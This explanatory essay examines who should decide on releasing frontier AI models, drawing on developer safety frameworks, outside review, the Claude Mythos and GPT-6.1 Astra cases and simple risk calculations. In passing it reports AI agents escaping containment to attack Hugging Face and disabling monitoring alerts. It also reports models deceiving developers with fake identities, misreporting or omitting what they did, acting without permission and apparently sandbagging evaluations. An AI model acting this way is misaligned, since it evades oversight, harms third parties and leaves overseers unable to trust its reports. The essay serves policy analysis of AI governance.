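# Who should decide whether a frontier AI model is released: the developer's own team or a wider circle, and how outside input can be gathered

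## What a release decision is and who takes it now

A release decision is the choice of whether to make an artificial intelligence (AI) model available and, if so, when, to whom and with what safeguards. It matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose systems that are among the most capable of their time. These models write text and software, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer without a person guiding each step. Few companies train them. The best known of these developers, or AI labs, are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini).

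A few people inside the developer usually decide whether to release a model, but the decision affects many people outside it. A model that finds software flaws helps engineers repair them, but it also helps thieves exploit them, and the thieves' victims had no part in the decision. People therefore disagree about whether the decision should rest with the developer's own team, which knows the model best, or with a wider circle that might include outside specialists, the public or the state.

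### The release options, and which of them a developer can undo

A developer has four main options, which differ in how many people they reach and in how much the developer can take back afterwards.

The narrowest form of release is internal. Employees use the model on the company's own code, research and documents, and the developer can switch it off at any time without cutting off any customers.

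The next option is to give access to selected partners. The model stays on the developer's servers, and only organisations the developer has approved may use it. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI did this on 5 November 2026 with a model built to find and exploit security flaws. Its researchers had already used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, so it had reason to be cautious. OpenAI gave the model to a small group of vetted customers and planned to extend it to all approved customers of the same programme over the following weeks. Widening access step by step in this way is called staged release.

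With paid access, almost anyone who signs up can use the model on the developer's servers, through an app or a programming interface. The model's weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine how it behaves, remain on the developer's machines, so the developer can still add filters, watch for misuse, close accounts or withdraw the model. It cannot undo what users have already done with the model's answers, or fully prevent distillation, which means training another model on those answers. OpenAI reported more distillation attempts when it released GPT-6 Cyber.

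The widest option is to publish the weights for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, alter it and train it to stop refusing requests. The developer can stop offering the file but cannot recall copies already downloaded. This is the only option that doesn't let it even partly correct a mistake after release, so it has to rely entirely on its judgement beforehand.

A narrow release is not necessarily the safe choice. According to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI has argued that broad access helps make AI safer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compared AI to cars, which society made safer with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people kept driving.

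### The documents: safety frameworks and system cards

Outsiders learn most of what they know about these choices from two kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published promise about which safeguards it will put in place before using or releasing a model with certain dangerous capabilities. A system card comes out with a particular model and reports the tests, the risks and the safeguards, so outsiders usually read it after the company has made its decision.

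Frameworks began as voluntary papers and have acquired some legal weight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this has happened. California's law SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) to meet both sets of rules. In it, the company promises a report on each covered model's risks and safeguards, in addition to the details it publishes in system cards.

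### The decision chain at OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out each step in the company's release decisions. Parts of it are now out of date, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting it. But the main bodies involved in the decisions were still in place in November, when the company described its procedures again.

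The process starts with automated tests, which OpenAI runs on every frontier model it plans to release externally. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The tests cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Each area has two thresholds. A model has High capability if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical capability if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. A significant change to an existing model, such as publishing its weights, can restart the process.

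The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research. If the model has crossed one, the group also reads a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that it works, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, request more testing, or judge the safeguards insufficient and propose other safeguards or a narrower release.

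All of these are recommendations. The decision belongs to what OpenAI calls its Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who may also accept whatever risk remains. Leadership appoints the advisory group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. It may also decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". A sceptical member can put an objection on the record, and the process gives someone senior the chance to see it, but the objection does not by itself delay the launch.

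The board of directors oversees the executives, particularly through its Safety and Security Committee. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. In an account of its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said that the committee can also delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. But the framework doesn't require the board to approve each launch beforehand, so the board's ability to intervene depends heavily on what the directors learn and how early. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, has similarly loose wording: the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee.

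Outsiders take part in this process at the company's invitation. OpenAI commits to working with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and if such testing is available and feasible. The advisory group "may opt" to ask independent experts for their views on the evidence. Under the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI likewise "may" solicit outside input. OpenAI has recently gone beyond what these documents say. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes November 2026 agreements that give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models and systems for assessment.

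Leadership also decides on changes to the Preparedness Framework, after a recommendation from the advisory group, just as it does for a release. The people bound by the rules can therefore rewrite them, subject to the board, which affects how much outsiders can rely on the process. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it publicly acknowledges the change and that it stays more protective than the competitor.

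### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, ties more capable models to stricter levels of protection. The company rewrote it in February 2026, and the detailed scoring by Stelling and colleagues covers the earlier version. Under that version, Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer, the only dedicated executive post for AI risk that the study found described in detail at any of twelve companies. Risk managers distinguish a "first line", who take the decisions, from a "second line", who advise and challenge them. Anthropic's text did not specify which line the officer belonged to, so the study could not establish whether the officer's role was to decide or to advise.

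Anthropic committed to sharing evaluation results, some in summary, with its staff, its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body with a role in the company's governance), government bodies and the public. Outside experts could contribute to its assessments of capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic also promised to pause the training of more capable models if it could not meet its own safeguard requirements, but used weaker language about models customers were already using. Like OpenAI, it reserved the right to lower its requirements if a competitor had already created the same danger.

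Google DeepMind publishes a Frontier Safety Framework built around Critical Capability Levels, points at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. Stelling and colleagues gave the version they examined 12% on governance, the third-lowest of the twelve scores. It scored zero on having an executive risk officer and zero on having a management committee on risk. Outside input on safeguards was optional and advisory. If a model reached a critical level and posed a material risk to public safety, the company "aimed" to share information with the appropriate government authorities. The low score means that people outside the company had little in writing from which to predict who would make the final decision. It does not prove that Google DeepMind decides carelessly.

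### What the frameworks leave open

Most of the industry's frameworks are similarly vague. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at SaferAI, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 18% overall and 20% on governance. They found that most of the documents use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for the most serious actions, including a pause in development, and don't clearly state who makes the final decision or holds a veto. That criticism fits OpenAI less well than others because its framework names the person who decides, though it is unclear how freely that person may do so.

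Some of the gaps bear directly on release decisions. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit, meaning staff who check whether the company follows its own procedures. Only G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, had set up a formal management committee on risk. No company stated a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that attempts to get round a model's refusals succeed less than 1% of the time. Without such a figure, the people deciding on each release also decide what counts as "sufficient safeguards". All twelve companies scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

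METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, inventoried what the published policies share in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements include conditions for halting development and an intention to have both internal and external oversight. This is compatible with the scores above, because companies commonly state that intention but seldom specify a mechanism for it.

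Such scoring measures whether a company has written a commitment down, so a firm that ignores a detailed document will outscore one with sound habits and a thin document. The criteria also come from industries with decades of accidents behind them, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their more informative figure is perhaps the 75% that a company would score on governance if it adopted the best provisions already found among its peers. Governance was also where the typical company fell furthest below what its peers had shown to be possible, and appointing a risk officer requires no scientific breakthrough.

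A related weakness is the evidence that reaches the people who decide. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse a system, and that documents such as system cards are unevenly adopted. If nobody has thought of a misuse, the people deciding on a release will not read about it in any report, however orderly the reporting chain.

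### Why internal use can matter before any release

Events in 2026 gave good reason to examine what developers do with a model before launch day, the usual focus of discussion about release decisions. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models (an agent is a model that acts on a computer by itself) reached the internet from a test environment that should have contained them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer had access to those experimental models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with models, and that the company learned of the attack only when Hugging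 Face told it.

These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who objected that the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since. The attack itself is not in dispute, and OpenAI has called it a "warning shot". Pachocki's explanation, as Constantin relates it, is that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The company had therefore made a consequential judgement about the model's abilities well before anybody would have met to discuss releasing it.

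OpenAI now divides a model's life into three stages: research, where the model runs in sealed test environments; internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work; and external deployment. The move from research to internal deployment matters because employees can then give the model wider access to the internet and to the company's messaging system, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November post. In the lawsuit, the Associated Press reported, the attorney general cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

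The April 2025 framework only partly covered this stage. It applied to agents for internal use if they represented a substantial advance in capability. However, it required sufficient safeguards during development only for models of Critical capability. For models of High capability, the requirement began at deployment. OpenAI has since moved its checkpoints earlier and requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error phase of training.

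An outsider brought in two weeks before a public launch may judge that launch well but have had no influence on the earlier decision to use the model internally, which had already exposed third parties to it. Outsiders also hear least about internal use, because a company that isn't selling the model has no customers to whom it must explain itself.

### Four roles for an outsider

Giving outsiders a "say" in a release decision can mean several things. The company may inform them of what it is doing, or consult them but keep the decision for itself. Outsiders may also verify the company's claims against the evidence, or hold a veto, which is a power to stop or delay the release.

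A hypothetical developer wants to open a new model to paying customers on 1 March. Its tests show that the model can find security flaws in ordinary business software. The developer has built a filter against misuse and reports that it stops 98% of harmful requests. A group of outside security specialists suspects the true figure is lower.

If the specialists have only a right to information, the company must send them its findings by an agreed date. The company doesn't have to reply to what they say, and the launch goes ahead on 1 March. The specialists can warn the press or future customers, but they have to rely on the facts the company chose to give them. If those facts arrive on launch day, the warning comes too late to change the plan.

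Under a duty to consult, the company must ask for the specialists' advice while the plan can still change, and give them enough information to form an opinion. If they advise waiting until April, the company must consider that advice, and a stricter version of the duty would require it to answer in writing. It may still launch on 1 March. The specialists will have been heard, and there may be a written record that could embarrass the company later if they turn out to be right.

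For verification, the company must give the specialists the model, the filter and the test records, and enough time to use them. The specialists make their own attempts and find that the filter stops 80 requests in 100. The company can no longer publish the figure of 98 in good faith, but it can still launch with a filter that stops 80. If its contract with the specialists lets it keep their report private, customers will never see the test or the result.

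If the specialists have a veto, the company needs their consent to launch. When they refuse, 1 March passes without a launch, and the company has to repair the filter, offer the model to a smaller group of vetted customers, or persuade the specialists that 80 is good enough. The veto shifts the burden of proof from the critics, who previously had to show that the launch was dangerous, to the company, which must show that it is safe. Unlike the weaker roles, a veto also needs rules on the grounds for refusal, how long the specialists may take, and who hears an appeal.

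A more powerful role in the decision does not always include the less powerful ones. Specialists who could veto the launch but had no access to the evidence would have read "98 of every 100" and quite possibly approved it. Full access would have shown them the mistake, but they would still have needed the veto to prevent it.

OpenAI currently informs readers through its system cards, and its Safety Advisory Group may choose to consult experts. The four firms that signed agreements in November 2026 have a verification role. The closest thing to a veto is the Safety and Security Committee's power to delay a release. That committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board, so it checks the executives from within the organisation. Four months after the attack on Hugging Face, California is asking a court to impose changes from outside.

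## The case for leaving the decision to a small internal team

The case for leaving a release decision to the developer's own people rests on five premises:

1. Insiders know the model best.
2. Delay has costs for users, for the people who defend computer systems and for the company.
3. Wide consultation leaks dangerous or commercially valuable information.
4. The public can hold a small group responsible for what it decides.
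5. Outsiders would not judge better.

If all of these hold, a wider circle makes the decision slower and riskier without improving it. Delay and leaks are rarely decisive on their own, though, because people will often accept them in exchange for a better decision. Much of the case therefore depends on what insiders know and whether outsiders could add to it.

### What insiders know

The people who trained a model have seen its earlier versions fail and have usually worked with it for weeks before any outsider uses it. Anthropic began using the first version of its Claude Mythos model internally on 24 February 2026, according to the AI Futures Notes blog post *Beware delaying public deployment*. The company announced the model six weeks later.

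Insiders also know how to read the test results. A score depends on test conditions, such as how much effort the model may put into each question. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September, carried a disclaimer that the scores were "the maximum at any effort". The people who ran the tests know how the model did at its ordinary settings, but a reader of the post may not.

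However, knowledge that nobody else can check is a weak basis for trust. Fortune quotes Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who pointed out that the Astra system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

Insiders can also be too optimistic about their own model. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in 0%. Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) recounts that the model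 created fake identities to deceive developers, posted comments from fake accounts against accurate security reviews and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. The two tests set different tasks, so neither result refutes the other, but anyone who took the 0% to describe Astra's general conduct would have been badly misled.

A defender of internal decisions can reply that outsiders face the same difficulty. In the AI Security Institute's simulations, too, the model often seemed aware that the situation wasn't real. The newsletter Transformer raised the concern that a model so good at recognising evaluations might behave well only to pass them. Insiders have a partial remedy, because they hold records of ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on a simulation of the company's internal traffic on Codex, its coding tool. Outsiders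 have nothing comparable unless the company shares it. That is a good reason for insiders to take part in the decision, but a much weaker one for them to decide alone. OpenAI did involve outsiders in the testing, and the same system card reports evaluations by the institute and Apollo Research.

### What a delay costs

A delay hurts the developer first. Jackson observed that when OpenAI held back a model in September, some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Users who stay go without the better product.

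Defenders also lose time while they wait for access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other developers would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. If the prediction is right, each week without access leaves defenders one less week to find and repair flaws before attackers have similar tools.

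The AI Futures Notes post adds a less obvious risk of delaying public release. While the public waits, the developer can keep using the model internally to build a more capable successor. If the internal model has goals that nobody intended, or serves only a small group of people, it can pass those goals or that loyalty on to the successor. A safety check just before public release may then come too late, because the successor may be capable enough to appear safe in tests or to escape from the company's servers. Outsiders also have less chance to react, because they have not seen what the newest models can do. The post therefore tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless the developer also slows down development and internal use.

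The danger that weighs against all this is that people will misuse a model as soon as they can get it. The same author accepts that delaying the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse probably reduces the risk in the short term. The author finds the effect of delay unclear over roughly one to five years, and "likely but not conclusively bad" over longer periods. Public release also lets rival developers use the model to speed up their own AI research, which the author considers plausibly the biggest drawback.

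Even if delay is harmful, it doesn't follow that a small team should decide, because a small team can also cause delay. Anthropic chose to hold Mythos back, and AI Futures Notes argues that the company should have released the model soon after training it. A wider circle that included people waiting for the model might have pressed for an earlier launch.

The best reply is that a small team can respond quickly to new evidence, not that it can launch earlier. It can change its mind within a day if a rival releases a similar model or a new test gives a bad result. A company that had promised to consult a panel would have to brief the members again and wait for their answer, whether the new evidence favored release or delay.

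### Secrecy

Some of the information that decision-makers need is dangerous to share. If a model has found a flaw in a widely used program, a description of that flaw helps attackers until somebody repairs it. Anthropic handled this by publishing cryptographic hashes for many of the flaws that Mythos had found. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It doesn't reveal the text, but once the company publishes the details, anyone can confirm that it had written them down earlier.

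Other information is commercially sensitive. According to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026), Fortune reported in March that Anthropic was testing Mythos, and the news lowered the share prices of cybersecurity firms. An adviser who knew such news in advance could trade on it or tell a competitor.

Keeping a decision in-house does not guarantee secrecy. News of Mythos got out before Anthropic had announced the model or asked the public about it. Sharing a model with outsiders does not always end secrecy either. Anthropic later gave Mythos to about 50 organisations, including Google, a direct competitor, and subsequently required new participants to meet its security standards before getting access.

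Unlike a panel of advisers, those organisations received a tool for repairing their own software and had strong reasons to keep quiet about what they found in it. A critic on the panel who thinks a launch is reckless has a reason to go to the press. But a critic can judge whether to release a model that finds flaws in every major operating system without learning what the flaws are. The need for secrecy justifies limiting what each adviser sees, and perhaps keeping the list of advisers short, but it seldom justifies refusing to consult anyone.

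### Responsibility

When one executive makes the decision, as at OpenAI, everybody knows whom to blame. If twenty outsiders shared the decision, each could blame the others, and the company could answer any later complaint by saying that independent experts had approved the launch.

For this to work, however, people must be able to find out who decided and on what evidence, and somebody must be able to impose a penalty. A developer controls much of that information, and nobody can hold it responsible for a mistake while it stays silent. Jackson complains that OpenAI seemingly took weeks to tell officials after its agents gained access to Australian government medical data.

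Legislators could correct this without giving outsiders a part in the decision. They could require companies to name the person who decides and to report incidents by a deadline, and they could make developers pay for the harm they cause. But liability applies only after the harm has happened, and it compensates victims only if they can trace the harm to a company that can afford to pay.

An AI Futures Notes post from about June 2026 also raises the concern that liability would delay public releases without affecting internal use, because internal use causes no direct harm. The attack on Hugging Face the next month weakened this argument.

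### Whether outsiders would judge better

Outside reviewers usually arrive late, know less about the model and may have commitments of their own, including to the company's rivals. They also disagree with one another, and when they do, a company bound to follow their advice would not know whose to follow. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the model's system card by the blogger thezvi, compares several assessments of its biological capabilities. OpenAI's own tests showed little change since GPT-6 Astra. Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found some improvements and some declines. Two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats.

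The disagreement may still have been useful. The blogger's best guess is that the model detected it was being tested and did worse than it could have. If so, Sequitur's result was the most valuable of the set, because it gave OpenAI reason to suspect that its own figures were too low.

Outsiders whose judgement is worse overall than that of insiders can still improve a decision by catching an important defect that the insiders missed. Insiders may share blind spots because they have the same training and are working towards the same launch date.

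Supporters of internal control can accept this and say that such a person should advise the team, not decide with it. A reviewer who finds a serious defect needs to tell the team, and a competent team will act on the warning. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on the team to listen. It also gives up part of the original position, since a team that seeks outside advice before every decision has already included outsiders in the process.

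### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Instead, it gave the model to selected organisations for defensive security work. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called this a departure from how developers had previously released proprietary frontier models.

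Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access to the model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

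The company's main reason was that Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, and had already found thousands of serious ones. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Mythos found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without catching it. Nolan (2026) reported that the company was concerned the model would make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely that year.

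Anthropic also said that it lacked safeguards good enough to block the model's most dangerous outputs, and that it would first try new ones on a less risky model. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, agreed with the restriction in a post titled *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing. By then the partners had found over 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, and checking, reporting and repairing them had become the slowest part of the work. Anthropic also explained its selection more clearly than in April. It said that a successful attack on any new member's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In October it announced three levels of access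 to its most capable models, for which security professionals could apply, and began moving Glasswing's members into one of them.

Anthropic alone chose the first group, and its selection was open to complaint. In its June announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that the group had not represented power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware well. Organisations in those industries that joined in June had waited eight weeks while others repaired their systems. A competitor of one of the launch partners might also ask why a private company had given its rival a head start. Amazon, Google and Microsoft both used the model and sold access to it through their cloud services. None of this proves favouritism, since these companies run much of the world's software.

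AI Futures Notes argues that giving a model to a limited number of partners forgoes most of the benefits of a public release, which would have shown everyone what such models could do. Its author did not think Mythos posed a significant risk of global catastrophe.

Confidentiality made these disputes hard to settle. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days, but only on what it could disclose, and partners would share information with one another "to the extent they're able". There were good security reasons for this, but a researcher outside the programme could not test the model to see whether it was dangerous enough to withhold. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work.

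The episode is evidence for internal judgement, because a developer recognised a danger in its own product and gave up general sales of it, at least for a time. However, nobody can know how many attacks a public launch would have caused, so the episode doesn't establish that the restriction was right. The developer might also have avoided its thin coverage of hospitals and power companies by talking to some of them.

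### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan. OpenAI confirmed this the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model the company shelved had fallen short in alignment tests, which assess whether a system follows human intent. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe.

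The researchers had to weigh these faults against an improvement. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. A model that works harder to get past obstacles may also be more likely to bypass a limit the user has set. Jain said in a statement, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

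Jain explained the decision, but press accounts do not identify who made it or report whether anyone objected. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a delegate would have had the authority to make it. Jackson called the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that no outside party appeared to have forced OpenAI to act.

The standard is also unclear. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* relays Jain's remark about "an extremely high bar" for models that the company ships to users. The model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the Wall Street Journal did not name them. None of the framework's published thresholds covers deception or exceeding authority, OpenAI's stated reasons for scrapping the release.

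Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. The system card, as thezvi quotes it, describes the new model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles when it reports on its work. That resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect and only slightly worse than GPT-6, or OpenAI may have accepted in November what it had rejected in September. An outsider can't tell which without comparable scores for all three models.

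Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the September decision but thinks someone else should have made it. He argues that developers have strong financial reasons to keep the best model on the market, and that a competitor might use OpenAI's delay to get ahead. He doubts that the announcement was merely a publicity stunt, because there were signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. He would object even if OpenAI had judged perfectly, because the next decision will depend on the same company's goodwill.

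Mythos and GPT-6.1 are both publicly known cases of restraint. They show that developers sometimes put safety before a launch, but not how often internal teams get the decision wrong. Estimating that would require knowing which releases went ahead over someone's objections and what outside reviewers would have advised at the time. Companies have little reason to disclose that an executive overruled a worried researcher.

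### When waiting pays

A simple calculation, here with invented numbers, can show how long a review is worth waiting for. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of a serious defect, which would cause 100 units of harm if the developer released it. An outside review would catch 30% of such defects, so it would prevent an expected 0.10 × 0.30 × 100 = 3 units of harm. If each day of delay does 0.5 units of harm, the review is worth waiting for as long as it takes less than six days.

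The company may not act on every warning. If it heeds only half of them, the review prevents 1.5 units of harm and justifies no more than three days. In general:

Longest worthwhile delay in days = (chance of a defect × share caught × share of warnings heeded × harm) ÷ cost per day

Six days is only the break-even point, and the best length may be much shorter if reviewers find most problems early. Suppose they catch 20% of defects in the first two days and another 10% in the next four. The first two days prevent 2 units of harm and cause 1. The remaining four prevent 1 unit and cause 2, so the company should stop after the second day.

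The calculation also leaves out false alarms. Suppose the review wrongly flags one in ten sound models, and each false alarm delays the launch by another ten days, a loss of 5 units. Since 90% of models are sound, the average loss is 0.9 × 0.1 × 5, or 0.45 units. This reduces the longest worthwhile delay from six days to about five. Real warnings also delay the launch, because the developer has to repair the defect.

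The 30% must also include only defects that the developer's own tests would have missed, or it overstates what the review adds. The harm depends on how the model is released. If the developer can limit the damage to 40 units by withdrawing the model quickly, the review justifies a delay of only 2.4 days. If the developer publishes the weights, a longer wait makes sense. Delaying the public launch also does not prevent harm from a model that employees are already using.

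Finally, the calculation counts everyone's losses and gains, whereas the developer may count only its own. Suppose the developer bears 0.4 of the 0.5 units lost to each day of delay, but only 10 of the 100 units of harm. The review is then worth 0.3 units to the developer, less than the 0.4 it loses from a single day of delay.

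## Why a small team can misjudge a release

The value of an outside review depends on why the developer's team missed a defect. The team may lack knowledge, its members may share a mistaken assumption, or they may have an interest in the outcome. These problems require different kinds of outsiders, and sometimes they don't require an outsider.

### Knowledge, assumptions and interests

A team of engineers may not know how someone in a mental health crisis interprets a chatbot's answers, and a psychiatrist could tell them. Often, though, somebody in the company already knows the crucial fact, but it never reaches the person who decides on the release. In those cases, the company needs better internal reporting more than outside expertise.

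A shared assumption is harder to correct because the team uses it to interpret new facts. If everyone believes a test environment is sealed, a strange log entry looks like a glitch. More colleagues with the same training will probably interpret the entry the same way, but someone who doesn't share the assumption may not.

Someone has a conflict of interest when they are supposed to judge a question impartially but gain from one of the answers. Suppose a launch is worth 4 units to the developer, and a serious defect would cause 100 units of harm, of which the developer would bear 10. If the developer counted all the harm, it would launch only when the chance of such a defect was below 4%, but if it counts only its own losses, it will launch at any chance below 40%. More information about the model would not fix this, because the developer can estimate the risk correctly and still launch too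 often. People who want to launch also tend to accept a good test result and re-examine a bad one, which can distort their estimate of the risk.

Evidence of such pressure at OpenAI comes mostly from people who have worked there. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, some of those who raised concerns with executives and the board concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection. The complaints were about how easily outsiders could steal the company's technology, so they make the pressure credible but don't show that it distorted any release decision.

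*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that someone should challenge each consequential decision before the company takes it, and that this person's pay and promotion should not depend on the decision going through. It adds that the company should record whether it accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge. An outsider does not automatically meet this standard, because a consultant who hopes for another contract has something to lose by objecting, whereas an employee in a protected post may not. The paper also warns against judging the decision-maker by results alone, since a surgeon can keep his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. An executive who expected blame for every bad outcome could likewise refuse releases that were worth the risk.

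### Several developers and one dangerous release

Even people with no selfish interest can release too much if each of them is able to act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

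Suppose five developers each have a model with the same dangerous capability, and releasing any of the five would do more harm than good. If each developer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its release safe, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59%. That leaves about a 41% chance that at least one releases its model. This can happen even if none of them is greedy or careless, because the most optimistic developer can release without the others' agreement.

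If N developers each independently have a chance p of wrongly releasing a model, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches certainty as N grows. Bostrom and colleagues derive p from the size of the harm. In their model, each agent estimates the value of acting, with a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single agent wrongly acts about 16% of the time, but at least one agent in a group of four does so about half the time.

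The 41% applies when several developers can each release the model. If only one could, the chance of a wrongful release would be 10%. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the curse, though it would leave the group exposed to that person's mistakes. The curse is therefore no objection to having one executive make a company's release decisions.

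But a company seldom faces this choice alone for long. Anthropic expected many others to match Claude Mythos within a year. A team that is about to release first should ask why the others haven't. If they could have released but chose not to, the team may simply be the most optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this justifies in a simple case where good and bad initiatives are equally likely. A lone agent should act if it estimates the initiative's value to be above zero, but when four agents can act, each should wait for an estimate of at least one standard deviation. This reasoning doesn't apply if the others have nothing to release yet, and rivals rarely tell one another whether they do.

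One developer's error could also lead another to reverse a correct decision, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both reserved the right to relax their rules in response to a competitor.

Real developers probably do not err independently, since they use similar tests. If all five shared one judgement in 80% of cases, the chance of a wrongful release would drop from 41% to about 16%. However, in roughly half of the cases where a wrongful release occurred, all five would release at once.

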